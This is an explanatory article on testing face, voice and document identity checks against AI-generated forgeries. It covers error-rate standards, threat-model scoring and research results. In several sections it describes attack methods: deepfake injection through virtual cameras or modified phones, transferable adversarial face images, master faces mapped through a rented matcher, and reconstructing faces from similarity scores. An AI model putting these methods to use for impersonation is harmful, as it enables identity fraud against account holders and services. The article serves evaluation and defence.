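# Testing and certifying face, voice and text identity checks against AI-generated attacks

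## How remote identity checks work and where attacks enter

A remote identity check establishes who a person is without an in-person meeting. Banks use these checks when customers open accounts by phone, governments use them when citizens claim benefits, and online platforms use them to confirm that an account belongs to a real person. The person usually submits a photo of an identity document and a short video of their face. Some services also collect a voice recording, typed text or answers to questions. All of this data comes from a device the service does not control, and generative AI (diffusion models, voice cloning and large language models, or LLMs) can now produce convincing forgeries of faces, documents, voices and text.

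The checks serve two purposes. *Identity proofing* establishes, usually once at enrolment, that an applicant is the real person they claim to be. *Authentication* confirms at each later visit that the same person has returned. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proofing rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which divide proofing into three steps. Resolution picks out the one person the applicant claims to be, validation confirms that the evidence is genuine and accurate, and verification confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant. Enrolment then ties the proven identity to an account and to whatever the customer will use to log in.

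### From document capture to later logins

A woman opening a bank account on her phone first photographs her driving licence in the bank's app. Software reads the name, date of birth and licence number, looks for signs of alteration, and compares the printed text with the barcode or machine-readable zone if the card has one. The bank also checks the details with the issuing authority or another trusted source.

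A camera captures much less of an identity card than a clerk can examine in person. *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a 2025 paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies (ANSSI and BSI) on enrolment in the EU's digital identity wallet, lists tactile features, microprint and responses to ultraviolet or infrared light among the security features that a remote check cannot sufficiently validate. The agencies prefer to have the phone read the document's chip, but some national laws restrict this.

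She then takes a selfie, normally a few seconds of video. A liveness check decides whether the video shows a living person in front of the camera. Some services ask her to turn her head or follow a random prompt, and others only analyse the video. A face match compares the selfie with the portrait on the licence, and a decision step combines the results. Under the ANSSI and BSI scheme, the face must be live, the document must be genuine and in the applicant's possession, and the two faces must match.

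When the customer logs in weeks later, the service compares her face or voice with a sample from enrolment, or her typing and writing with a stored profile. It no longer checks her against a government document, so if an impostor passed proofing and enrolled in her name, every later login by that impostor is a correct match. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allows biometrics at login only together with a physical authenticator, something the customer has. It counts keystroke patterns and typing speed as biometrics, and it prohibits voice comparison. NIST wrote these rules for US federal agencies, and private companies follow them voluntarily.

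### Matching and attack detection

Face matching settles whether two images show the same person. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, an *embedding*. Training has pushed embeddings of one person close together and those of different people apart. The software then calculates how similar two embeddings a and b are, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

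The score is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The operator sets a threshold, and any pair that scores at or above it counts as a match. Speaker recognition works the same way, using embeddings of recorded speech.

This calculation does not depend on how the image was made. A perfect copy of the customer's selfie has the same embedding as the original, so it gets the same score and passes every threshold that the original passes. A better matcher does not help, because it also recognises the customer more reliably in the copy. NIST limits the use of biometrics at login partly because the false match rate does not account for active impersonation, and partly because biometric characteristics are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face.

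A second component therefore has to check whether a real person is present at that moment. Presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, examines cues such as skin texture, depth, the edges of a screen, or a reaction to a prompt. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login technology, lists matching and PAD as separate functions to test in its certification rules, *Biometrics Requirements* (2024).

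An impostor can pass a remote identity check even when its face verifier and liveness detector both work as designed. In *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) model bank onboarding as a system that accepts a customer when both components return a positive result. Their attacker holds the victim's document and generates a video of the victim's face in real time. The generated face passes the verifier because it looks like the victim's, and it passes the liveness detector because it can perform any movement the service requests. Amada and colleagues infer this from the system's design and give no success rate for the attack. A detector that searches the video for traces of generation may still catch the forgery, and they build one.

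### Where attacks enter

In a *presentation attack*, someone shows or plays a fake to the genuine camera or microphone. In an *injection attack*, someone replaces the sensor's data with other media before the verifier analyses the data, so the genuine camera may never have recorded the scene. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give the wrong answer.

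| Step | What the service needs to know | What can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Document capture | What does the card say and show? | Presentation: a forged card, a printout, a card on a screen. Injection: an edited or generated image |
| Document check | Is the card genuine and unaltered? | Perturbation aimed at the forgery detector |
| Selfie capture | What does the applicant look like? | Presentation: a print, screen or mask. Injection: a replayed or generated video |
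| Liveness check | Is a real person here now? | Perturbation aimed at the attack detector |
| Face match | Is it the person in the portrait? | Perturbation aimed at the matcher |
| Later login | Has the same person come back? | Presentation: a fake face, or a cloned voice from a loudspeaker. Injection: forged video, audio or typing data. Generated text needs neither route, since anyone can type or paste it |

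Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, lists nine points between the sensor and the decision where an attacker could interfere. Presentation and injection attacks target two of them. At the others, the attacker overrides a component, alters the processed sample or the stored reference, or changes the score or the decision. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on document checks, also includes tampering with scores, logs and the final response. These attacks generally require breaching the service's software or servers, and ordinary information security deals with them.

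Injection appeals to forgers because the media arrive with little or no loss of quality and there is no screen to detect. A deepfake shown to a camera on a screen loses image quality, and according to Carta, the best liveness detectors now spot screens easily.

Sources differ on how much protection PAD still offers at that point. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) holds that the attacker no longer needs to defeat presentation-level defences. Temoshok and colleagues are more cautious. They say the forged media must still get past whatever active or passive detection the service runs, which makes the attack harder, though not always hard enough. The answer probably depends on what the detector measures. A detector that looks for paper or glare will find neither in an injected video, but the forger's software must still respond to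 a request for a random movement.

A perturbation has to reach the model by one of the same two routes. If the forger shows it to a camera, for instance as a printed pattern, it has to work despite changes in lighting, angle and compression. If the forger injects it, its pixel values change less before they reach the model. The forger can add the perturbation to a generated face or to an otherwise genuine picture of someone else.

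### How generative models make faces, voices and text

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. In training, a program mixes real images with random noise in known proportions, and the network learns to estimate the clean image from each mixture. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method called flow matching. If x₀ is pure noise and x₁ is a clean video in compressed form, the mixture at noise level σ is (1 − σ)x₁ + σx₀, and the network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in steps until σ reaches zero. Extra inputs, such as a photograph of the person to imitate, steer the result. A *face swap* changes the identity in an existing video but keeps the pose, expression, lighting and background. *VFace* (2026) describes a common approach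 in which the model fills in a masked face, guided by identity features and facial landmarks. *Face reenactment* keeps the identity and changes the expressions and movements.

Luo and colleagues also trained such a generator to score well on face matching. They took 64 videos and swapped in faces that ranged from the same person to a very different one. Identity similarity changed by more than 0.75 across the pairs, but the error that such models normally train on changed by less than 0.05, so training on that error alone does little to make a network get the identity right. They therefore added a second penalty, one minus the cosine similarity between the face-recognition embeddings of the generated frame and of the person to imitate. A bank's matcher calculates the same kind of score, though usually with a different network. The finished system produces 20 frames a second on one consumer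 graphics card and stays stable for up to ten minutes, far longer than a selfie takes.

Voice cloning from a short sample requires no training on the victim's voice. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an encoder condenses the sample into a speaker embedding that captures timbre. A second network takes this embedding and the text to speak, and predicts a sequence of speech tokens, small units that stand for sounds. A flow-matching model turns the tokens into a spectrogram, a map of sound energy by time and pitch, and a network called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into audio. The system needs no transcript of the sample and can make the voice speak a language that the sample does not contain. Cloning does not need special hardware either. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that runs in real time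 on a laptop or smartphone.

Voice-cloning developers measure how closely a clone matches the original voice using speaker-verification networks, the technology that voice logins rely on. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports that a video generator adapted for voice cloning scored higher than five dedicated cloning systems on three such networks, across 674 speaker-text pairs. High similarity scores are a concern for any service that relies on voice matching alone, but the rate at which a service would accept cloned voices depends on its own network and threshold.

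An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by repeating that prediction. It can imitate a person's writing style from examples of their messages, and it can use stolen personal details to answer questions about them and keep up a conversation. An LLM that operates other software can also fill in many applications and adapt its answers to each, which saves the attacker labour. Temoshok and colleagues list automated enrolment among the threats to proofing, and give the example of bots that submit benefits claims using stolen data. They describe AI as a way for attackers to carry out or scale existing threats, rather than as a separate threat.

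### Error rates and thresholds

A matcher can make two kinds of error. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons of different people that wrongly match, and the *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that wrongly fail. Raising the match threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. Operators usually favour a low FMR, since a genuine customer who fails can try again. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one of the more than 350 face-matching algorithms in NIST's test, ranked 112th in its best category, had an FNMR of 0.0108 at an FMR of 0.000001. It wrongly rejected about one in 93 same-person pairs at a setting where one in a million pairs of different people matched. This FMR is measured on people who make no effort to resemble anyone else.

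ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing PAD, defines two error rates specific to attack detection. APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks that the detector classes as genuine. BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of honest attempts by genuine users, called *bona fide* attempts, that it classes as attacks. For the full system, IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) is the share of impostor attacks that pass both attack detection and matching.

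In this example with invented counts, a laboratory tests a system with 200 screen replays, all made in the same way, and 1,000 bona fide attempts. The system's detector scores each attempt from 0 (fake) to 100 (genuine) and passes any attempt that scores at or above a set threshold.

| Detector threshold | Attacks passed, of 200 | APCER | Genuine users refused, of 1,000 | BPCER | Attacks that also match | IAPAR |
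|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 12% | 10 | 1% | 18 | 9% |
| 55 | 8 | 4% | 40 | 4% | 6 | 3% |
| 70 | 2 | 1% | 130 | 13% | 2 | 1% |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 70 cuts the number of attacks that pass the detector from 24 to 2, but increases rejections of genuine users from 10 to 130. At 55, the detector passes 4% of attacks and rejects 4% of genuine users. This shared value is the *equal error rate* (EER), which researchers quote for both matchers and attack detectors. The EER summarizes a system in one number, but it describes performance at a threshold the operator may not intend to use.

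At 55, eight replays pass the detector and six of those match the victim, so IAPAR is 6/200, or 3%. If the replays had been perfect copies, all eight would have matched and IAPAR would have been 4%, because the matcher rejects only poor likenesses. An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition, for example in a search for duplicate accounts, doesn't need to match anyone.

The ISO/IEC standard calculates APCER separately for each *attack species*, a class of fakes made in the same way, because an average can hide a complete failure. In the standard's example with ten species, one system detects every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. An attacker who finds the tenth species defeats that system every time. Another system detects only 85% overall but doesn't fail completely on any species.

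Temoshok and colleagues define the *document false acceptance rate* (DFAR) as the share of fraudulent documents the system accepts, and the *document false rejection rate* (DFRR) as the share of genuine documents it rejects. A genuine applicant must pass the document check, the liveness check and the face match, and each adds to the chance of refusal. If the error rates are 6% for the document check (DFRR), 4% for the liveness check (BPCER) and 1% for the face match (FNMR), and the errors are independent, about 11% of genuine applicants would fail at the first attempt.

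## Setting the target: which attackers and which error rates

No laboratory can test an identity check against every possible forger, so whoever builds or buys the check has to decide in advance which attackers it should stop and how often it may fail. A *threat model* describes those attackers: what they want, what resources they have and what they spend on each attempt. In a formal evaluation, the threat model goes into the *security target*, the document that states what the product protects, against which threats and by what means. The laboratory develops its attacks from that document.

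### Writing a threat model

A forger who impersonates a victim using the victim's own document needs a face that matches the portrait on it. A forger who wants to enrol a person who does not exist can use one generated face for both the document and the selfie, so the two will match. Only the document check, the comparison with official records and the detection of fakes can then stop the application.

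Both goals are common. The verification company Shufti classed 42.3% of the deepfake fraud it tracked in 2025 as entirely synthetic faces, 17.6% as a victim's face swapped onto the attacker, and 28.1% as manipulated live video, which could serve either goal (ASIS International, 2026). Other companies sort fraud differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. In September 2026, the identity-check company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a taxonomy to give the industry common terms (Singal, 2026, *Beyond 'deepfake'*).

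The threat model should also state what material the forger has on the victim, and should assume at least a photo from social media. Persona (2026) describes fraud marketplaces that sold a person's details, documents and video selfies together for $12. Some of the people in these videos were tricked into recording them, and others were paid but didn't fully understand the purpose. A genuine recording contains no traces of generation for a detector to find, and three quarters of the injected selfies that Persona caught in early 2026 involved no AI. A complete synthetic identity seems to cost more. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives the lowest price as $200.

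Most forgers know only what any customer can see, such as the prompts and the final result, but someone who has studied the detector can design an *adaptive attack* around it. Control of the capture device matters as much as knowledge. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) describes a test of European age checks using three setups: a second screen held up to the camera, a simulated phone on a laptop, and a *rooted* phone, whose user has removed the operating system's restrictions. Ten of the 15 providers offered age estimation from a selfie, and even the least effective setup, the screen, got past five of those ten. These results don't carry over directly to identity checks, which would also have compared the face with a document, but a threat model that leaves out control of the camera feed is probably too optimistic. Of the injection attacks that Persona caught, 82% used a virtual camera,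 which is software that imitates a camera, and the rest came from modified phones.

The number of tries changes what an error rate means. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real tries are less independent, because a detector will mostly give the same answer if it is sent the same video a hundred times. A forger who changes the face and the generator each time comes closer to independence. Limiting the number of tries per applicant does little against someone who applies under thousands of names.

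A forger makes money when the success rate p is greater than c/G, where c is the cost of a try and G is the gain from a success. Persona notes that one missed fraud costs some companies a few dollars and others tens of thousands. Suppose the forger gains what the company loses and buys a new $12 package for every try. A $20,000 fraud is then profitable at any success rate above 0.06%, or about one in 1,700, while a $5 fraud loses money even if every try succeeds. But if software reuses the material and fills in the forms for 10 cents a try, the $5 fraud is profitable at success rates above 2%.

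The same bank may need to describe two very different attackers. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Invented people, in bulk | One targeted victim |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Collect sign-up bonuses | Take out a loan in the victim's name |
| Material | Generated faces and documents | Scan of the victim's document, photos and video |
| Knowledge | What any customer sees | Has taken the bank's app apart |
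| Control of the camera | Virtual camera on a computer | Modified phone |
| Tries | Thousands, each under a new name | A few before the bank notices |
| Cost per try | $0.10 | $500 |
| Gain per success | $20 | $20,000 |
| Pays above a success rate of | 0.5% | 2.5% |

A crude, cheap attack is profitable at a lower success rate than an expensive one, so the bank must set a stricter limit on its success rate to make it unprofitable. The expensive attack still does more damage each time it works.

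Statistics on past fraud help fill in such a table, but they overstate the share of crude attacks. Persona examined 27 million selfies that its checks had rejected for fraud-related reasons. Of these, 86% were presentation attacks and 23.5% contained AI-generated or AI-altered content. The data omit forgeries that passed, which are presumably the better ones. Persona also counts every retry separately, which gives a lot of weight to bots that submit hundreds of thousands of poor fakes.

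### Rating the difficulty of an attack

A threat model needs a cut-off between the attacks a product must resist and those its owner will tolerate. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of standard 25456, proposes setting this cut-off with a points system adapted from one for smartcards. The committee may still change the values.

The laboratory scores each successful attack twice on seven criteria. *Discovery* covers the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works. *Exploitation* covers the effort of repeating it under operational conditions, with the information and tools from discovery already in hand. In this table, the number before each slash is for discovery and the number after it is for exploitation:

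| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Time, in working days | Under an hour 0/0; under 1 day 1/3; under 3 days 2/4; under 7 days 3/6; under 25 days 6/8; over 25 days 10/10 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several unrelated fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Equipment | Standard 0/0; specialised 2/4; bespoke 4/6; several bespoke items 6/10 |
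| Access to the product | Easy 0/0; moderate 2/2; difficult 4/4 |
| Access to the victim's biometrics | Not needed or easy 0/0; moderate 4/4; difficult 8/8 |
| Scrutiny during the attempt | None 0/0; a trained operator watching remotely 2/3 |

The total points give the attack's level. A total of 0 to 9 is unrated, 10 to 19 is basic, 20 to 29 is enhanced basic, 30 to 39 is substantial, and 40 or more is high. For time, equipment and scrutiny, the laboratory can also enter "not practical", which means that only a powerful organisation, such as an intelligence agency, could carry out the attack.

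The draft describes attack scenarios similar to the two below but does not score them, so the levels chosen here are judgements.

In the first example, a forger prepares a deepfake video of a victim and feeds it to a bank's web page, which asks for a short selfie video without random prompts. Finding a working combination takes a proficient person two days (2 points for time, 2 for expertise). The software is public and runs on an ordinary computer, the victim's photos are online, the page allows unlimited tries and nobody is watching, so every other discovery score is 0. Repeating the attack on another victim takes a layperson a few hours (3 for time). The total is 7, and the attack is unrated.

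In the second example, the bank accepts only selfies from its phone app, which requires random movements and checks for signs of tampering. A specialist in mobile security and a specialist in face animation spend three months taking the app apart and building a live forgery (10 for time, 7 for expertise). The published app contains all the product information they need (0). They capture the forger's own face with a 3D camera, which the draft lists as specialised equipment (2). They prepare the attack with the app's limit on tries switched off, which counts as moderate access (2). A volunteer's face is enough at this stage and there is no operator, so neither adds points to the discovery total of 21.

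To repeat the attack on a real victim, an expert needs five days (6 points for time, 4 for expertise) and the same camera (4). The expert also has to tune the attack to the live service's unknown settings (2) and get footage of the victim from several angles, probably through direct contact (4). These exploitation scores add up to 20, bringing the attack's total to 41, which rates it as high-level.

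Then the tools improve. The draft already mentions that an attacker may find a modified phone system online with a virtual camera built in, which would remove most of the reverse engineering. The video generator that Luo and colleagues built runs in real time on one consumer graphics card. If someone combines such tools and publishes the result, and it works from a single photo, a proficient person could get the attack running within a week and repeat it within a day. The last column shows the new score:

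| Criterion | Deepfake on a web page | App attack when first found | App attack with public tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 + 3 | 10 + 6 | 3 + 3 |
| Expertise | 2 + 0 | 7 + 4 | 2 + 2 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 0 + 0 | 2 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Victim's biometrics | 0 + 0 | 0 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| Scrutiny | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
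| Total | 4 + 3 = 7 | 21 + 20 = 41 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Level | Unrated | High | Basic |

The app has not changed, but the attack's rating has dropped from high to basic. Under the draft's rules, an evaluation at the substantial level disregards a successful attack rated high and records it as a residual risk. The same attack could therefore be disregarded one year and cause the app to fail the next. A note in the ISO/IEC draft states that an attack's level can vary over time.

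Small differences in judgement can also change an attack's rating when its score is near a boundary. If a second laboratory decided that repeating the web attack takes a proficient person, and that discovery takes four days instead of two, the score would rise from 7 to 10 and the attack would count as basic. The bank can also raise the score by having a trained operator watch each session remotely, which adds 5 points even if the forger needs no better video to fool the operator.

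The total score is a poor guide to automated fraud because it includes all the points for discovering an attack, however many people later reuse it. An attack with 21 points for discovery and none for exploitation would rate as enhanced basic, yet after the first success any layperson could repeat it within an hour. Assessing the risk of bulk fraud therefore requires looking at the exploitation score separately. The rating also doesn't reflect how often the attack works, since the draft treats a vulnerability as exploitable after the laboratory has reproduced the attack once.

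### The error rates NIST requires for proofing

An attack rating does not set an acceptable error rate. The July 2025 proofing rules by Temoshok and colleagues set several. All the limits in this table are mandatory for a service that follows the rules and uses the technique in question:

| Measure | Limit | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| FMR | 1 in 10,000 or better | One-to-one biometric comparison |
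| FNMR | 1 in 100 or better | One-to-one biometric comparison |
| Demographic differences | No group more than 25% worse than the overall population | Biometric verification |
| False positive identifications | 1 in 1,000 searches or better | Searching a database for an applicant who may already be enrolled |
| IAPAR | Below 0.07 | Biometrics collected remotely |
| DFAR | 0.1 or less | Automated inspection of document images |
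| DFRR | 0.1 or less | Automated inspection of document images |

The demographic limit is relative to the overall error rate. If the overall FNMR is 0.006, no group's FNMR may exceed 0.0075. The groups must include sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and the service must use one threshold for everyone. Both worked examples in the rules concern matching errors. Services must also have their attack detectors tested across demographic groups, but the rules set no maximum BPCER for any group or for users as a whole.

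The limits are much looser for attacks than for ordinary errors. They allow a stranger who isn't trying to impersonate anyone to match in at most 1 of 10,000 comparisons, but an impostor using a fake can succeed in almost 7 of 100 attempts, about 700 times as often. Automated document inspection may accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents. Each limit applies to a separate component, and the chance of passing a complete check depends on how the components combine.

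How strict the IAPAR limit is in practice also depends heavily on the choice of fakes. Temoshok and colleagues require tests that conform to the ISO/IEC standard for presentation attacks, but they do not list the fakes a laboratory must use. An IAPAR below 0.07 therefore means little without the test's threat model.

Independent laboratories must test the biometric algorithms periodically, but for document inspection the rules only recommend this. Services have to publish the results of both kinds of test. The document limits do not apply to cryptographic checks, such as reading a passport's chip.

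### Threats without a number

The NIST rules set no maximum success rate for injection attacks. Services must use technical controls, such as detecting virtual cameras and emulators, to increase confidence that the media came from a genuine sensor. They must also analyse everything the applicant submits for signs of forgery, and send it over authenticated, protected channels. Before relying on automated image analysis, they must test it on genuine media and available forgeries, record the kinds of forgery and the share it missed, and give this information on request to organisations that rely on the check. A detector that misses half of the forgeries could meet this requirement if the service has documented that figure.

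Several stronger measures are only recommendations. They include authenticating the camera or having the device attest to its own state, looking for the signatures of known generators, and adding manual review.

Staff who compare faces or inspect documents by eye need training and yearly reassessment, and in live video sessions they must add random requests, such as to move an object between the camera and the face. The rules set no pass mark for these staff, and no separate limit for adversarial perturbations or for *morphs*, images that blend two faces so that both people match. The FMR limit concerns ordinary strangers and covers neither attack. The service has to set its own limit for all of these threats, and the break-even rate from its threat model is a reasonable place to start.

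### How authentication differs

At login, the forger usually needs more than a face. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the authentication volume, allows a biometric to serve as an *activation factor*, which unlocks an authenticator such as an app on the customer's phone. The authenticator then completes the login. A threat model for login therefore has to cover how the forger obtains or takes control of the phone. Needing the phone makes bulk attacks much harder than at enrolment, where forgers use their own devices. Voice needs no error limit here because NIST excludes it.

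NIST also limits consecutive failures when a biometric activates an authenticator, and requires the software to erase the sample immediately after use. The number of tries matters even for one-time codes sent to a separate device, which must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes. A random guess at a six-digit code has a one in a million chance of being right, but the service must still limit failed attempts on the account, and requesting a new code must not reset the count. An impostor is a hundred times more likely to pass by chance a face matcher that just meets the proofing limit of 1 in 10,000 than to guess the code.

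## Testing face matching against lookalikes, morphs and altered images

NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 covers only *zero-effort impostors*, the biometric standards' term for strangers who aren't trying to impersonate anyone. Fraudsters choose a victim who looks like them, alter their own photo, or get a document whose portrait matches two people. A matcher test measures how often such images match, assuming they get past the liveness check.

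A good photo of the victim will match at any threshold, so testing that case has little value. The useful tests cover attackers who have no such photo, or who need an image that also passes for someone else.

### Lookalikes in the Remote Identity Validation Rally

Someone with a stack of stolen licences will use the one whose owner looks most like them. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measured how much this helps in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Sixteen commercial systems compared selfies of 1,632 volunteers, taken on three smartphone models, with photos on state-issued identity cards. DHS set two pass marks for each error rate, a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal", which Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* lists:

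| Measure | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selfies the system could not process | 5% | 1% |
| Document images the system could not process | 5% | 1% |
| FNMR | 5% | 1% |
| FMR | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Ten systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals. Three had a false non-match rate (FNMR) above 50%, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, and some had trouble even finding and cropping the portrait on the card.

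DHS then repeated the FMR analysis with pairs of people of similar age, sex and race. The median system's FMR was 11 times higher. Only seven of the 16 systems still had an acceptable FMR, and only three met the 0.01% goal. Of those three, only Paravision's had also met all the other goals, so the other four of the five leading systems missed the FMR goal in this analysis.

One of those four belonged to the verification company Shufti. *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025* (Fayyaz, 2026) gives 146 false matches in about 7.9 million random pairs, or 0.002%, which is well within the goal. It also gives 50 false matches in about 250,000 lookalike pairs, or 0.02%, which is twice the goal. The other two systems that met the lookalike goal missed at least one ordinary goal. The lookalike FMR needs to be read together with the FNMR, because a matcher can keep lookalikes out by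 refusing many genuine customers.

Random pairs make a matcher look better than it is because many of them differ in sex or by decades in age. A NIST presentation on measuring the false match rate (FMR) recommends pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Identical twins are the extreme case, and about 0.7% of people in the US have an identical twin, according to slides by the NIST researcher Patrick Grother. Ordinary accuracy is also becoming less useful for choosing a product, because the leading algorithms are converging on similar scores, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*.

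The impostors in this part of the Rally were all real people. DHS is now extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated documents. Kimery (2026) describes the plans in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*.

### Faces that match many people

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can still do better than a random photo. Embeddings are spread unevenly, so a face whose embedding lies in a crowded region, called a *master face*, matches more people than average. Earlier master faces barely worked on modern matchers, but Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, found a way to tailor them to a particular matcher. Many services rent their matcher from a cloud provider, and anyone can buy access to the same one. Attackers can use it to compare photos from their own collection and learn where the crowded regions are.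 For Amazon's Rekognition, this had a one-time cost of about $100.

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, five tries with random photos matched 0.049% of the people in one test set, and five master faces matched 0.143%. With 30 tries, the figures were 0.29% and 0.82%. An open-source matcher was easier to fool, with 0.44% matched in five tries and 1.7% in 30. The largest improvement over random photos was 9.5 times, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, but the attack matched only 0.076% of the faces at that setting, so the 9.5 figure is based on only a few matches.

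These rates are low for a single account, but they matter more when a service searches all its customers for the face instead of first asking who is logging in. The chance of at least one match then grows with the number of customers, as it does with repeated tries. If the matches are independent, five master faces that match 0.143% of people have about a 76% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 customers, compared with 39% for random photos.

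Paik and Hwang suggest that providers add random noise to the scores they return, which would make the attacker's map less accurate. Honest clients would also get less precise scores, and nobody has yet measured how much noise is enough. A bank can also limit the number of attempts and avoid disclosing which vendor's matcher it uses, although outsiders can often work out the vendor.

### Altered images and transfer between models

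An attacker can impersonate a particular person by altering a photo until its embedding is close to the victim's. An attacker who has the model can calculate which small changes raise the similarity score and apply them step by step. Without the model, they can calculate the changes on freely available models and rely on *transfer*, meaning that an image that fools several matchers often fools another.

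Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, tested transfer on four open-source matchers, using three to make each image and the fourth as the target. Their attack needs a photo of the victim and takes about 88 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. A diffusion model makes the changes, so they look like natural facial features instead of noise, and the image still closely resembles the original photo. Across 2,000 pairs of people, 85.9% of the altered images matched the victim, compared with 4.3% of the unaltered ones. Older attacks that add pixel noise succeeded 41% to 70% of the time. Success rates also varied by target, from 63% on one matcher to about 96% on another.

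Ahmadieh and Karimian set each matcher to accept 1% of impostors, a hundred times NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 for identity proofing. Attacks would succeed less often at that limit, but a bank can't work out from their results how much less often. They also tried a commercial service, Face++, but reported its similarity scores rather than a success rate.

Some altered images only prevent recognition. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) printed a grey pattern to wear on the forehead. Designing it took about 10,000 queries to one matcher, and it also worked on a second matcher not used in the design. Such a patch doesn't help the wearer pass as a chosen victim, but it could help someone enrol twice.

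The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which adds altered images with correct labels to the training data. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that one perturbation attack succeeded less than 4% of the time against matchers trained this way. However, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026), the training distorts the embedding space, so the matcher makes more mistakes on ordinary photos. As an alternative, the survey describes a separate module that detects or cleans altered images and leaves the matcher unchanged.

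Cleaning images is risky when the attack is unknown. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *StyleAT* that one cleaning method worked against an existing attack but made results worse against their own. Their adversarial training took days, but it raised accuracy under their own attack by up to 28.6%, compared with at most 6% for general-purpose defences. It also raised accuracy by up to 46.3% under the existing attack, which they had left out of the training. The attacks in these tests tried to prevent recognition, so the gains may not carry over to impersonation. They also do not set a mathematical limit on what a perturbation can do.

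### Faces reconstructed from scores

Some attackers can build a matching face without ever seeing the victim. Suppose a service compares any submitted face with a customer's enrolled face and returns the similarity score. If xᵢ is the embedding of the attacker's i-th photo and y is the embedding of the enrolled face, the score is

sᵢ = xᵢ · y + εᵢ

where εᵢ is an error that arises because the attacker has to calculate xᵢ with a different model. Each score gives one equation for y. After enough of them the attacker can estimate y, and a neural network trained to turn embeddings back into pictures produces a face.

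Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, a study from August 2026, asked whether this works at the strict thresholds that high-security services use. They allowed 100 scores per victim, where many earlier attacks needed thousands. An older 100-score attack had failed at such settings. Its faces reached an average similarity of 0.33 with the victim, and one matcher's threshold for an FMR of 1 in a million was about 0.52. Kim and colleagues traced the shortfall to three sources: the mismatch between the models, the limited information in 100 scores, and the imperfect picture generator. They reduced all three and tested the improved attack on Amazon Rekognition and three open-source matchers:

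| System | Setting | Victims impersonated |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | Score of 80, the default | 99.9–100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | Score of 99, recommended for law enforcement | 92.8%, 95.2% and 96.9% on three photo collections |
| Three open-source matchers | FMR of 1 in a million | 32.6–89.3% |

The older attack succeeded against at most 0.33% of victims when Kim and colleagues repeated it on Rekognition at a score of 99. Amazon does not publish how it calculates its scores, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which FMR a score of 99 corresponds to. For the open-source matchers, the researchers estimated the thresholds from random samples of 4,096 people, or about 8.4 million pairs each. The success rate was lowest against the matcher least similar to the attacker's own model.

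Raising the threshold further would be a poor defence, because some reconstructed faces scored higher than a second genuine photo of the victim. Human review would work better, since the pictures barely resemble the victims to the human eye. The researchers sent the images directly to the matcher and did not test whether they would still match after being printed or captured by a camera.

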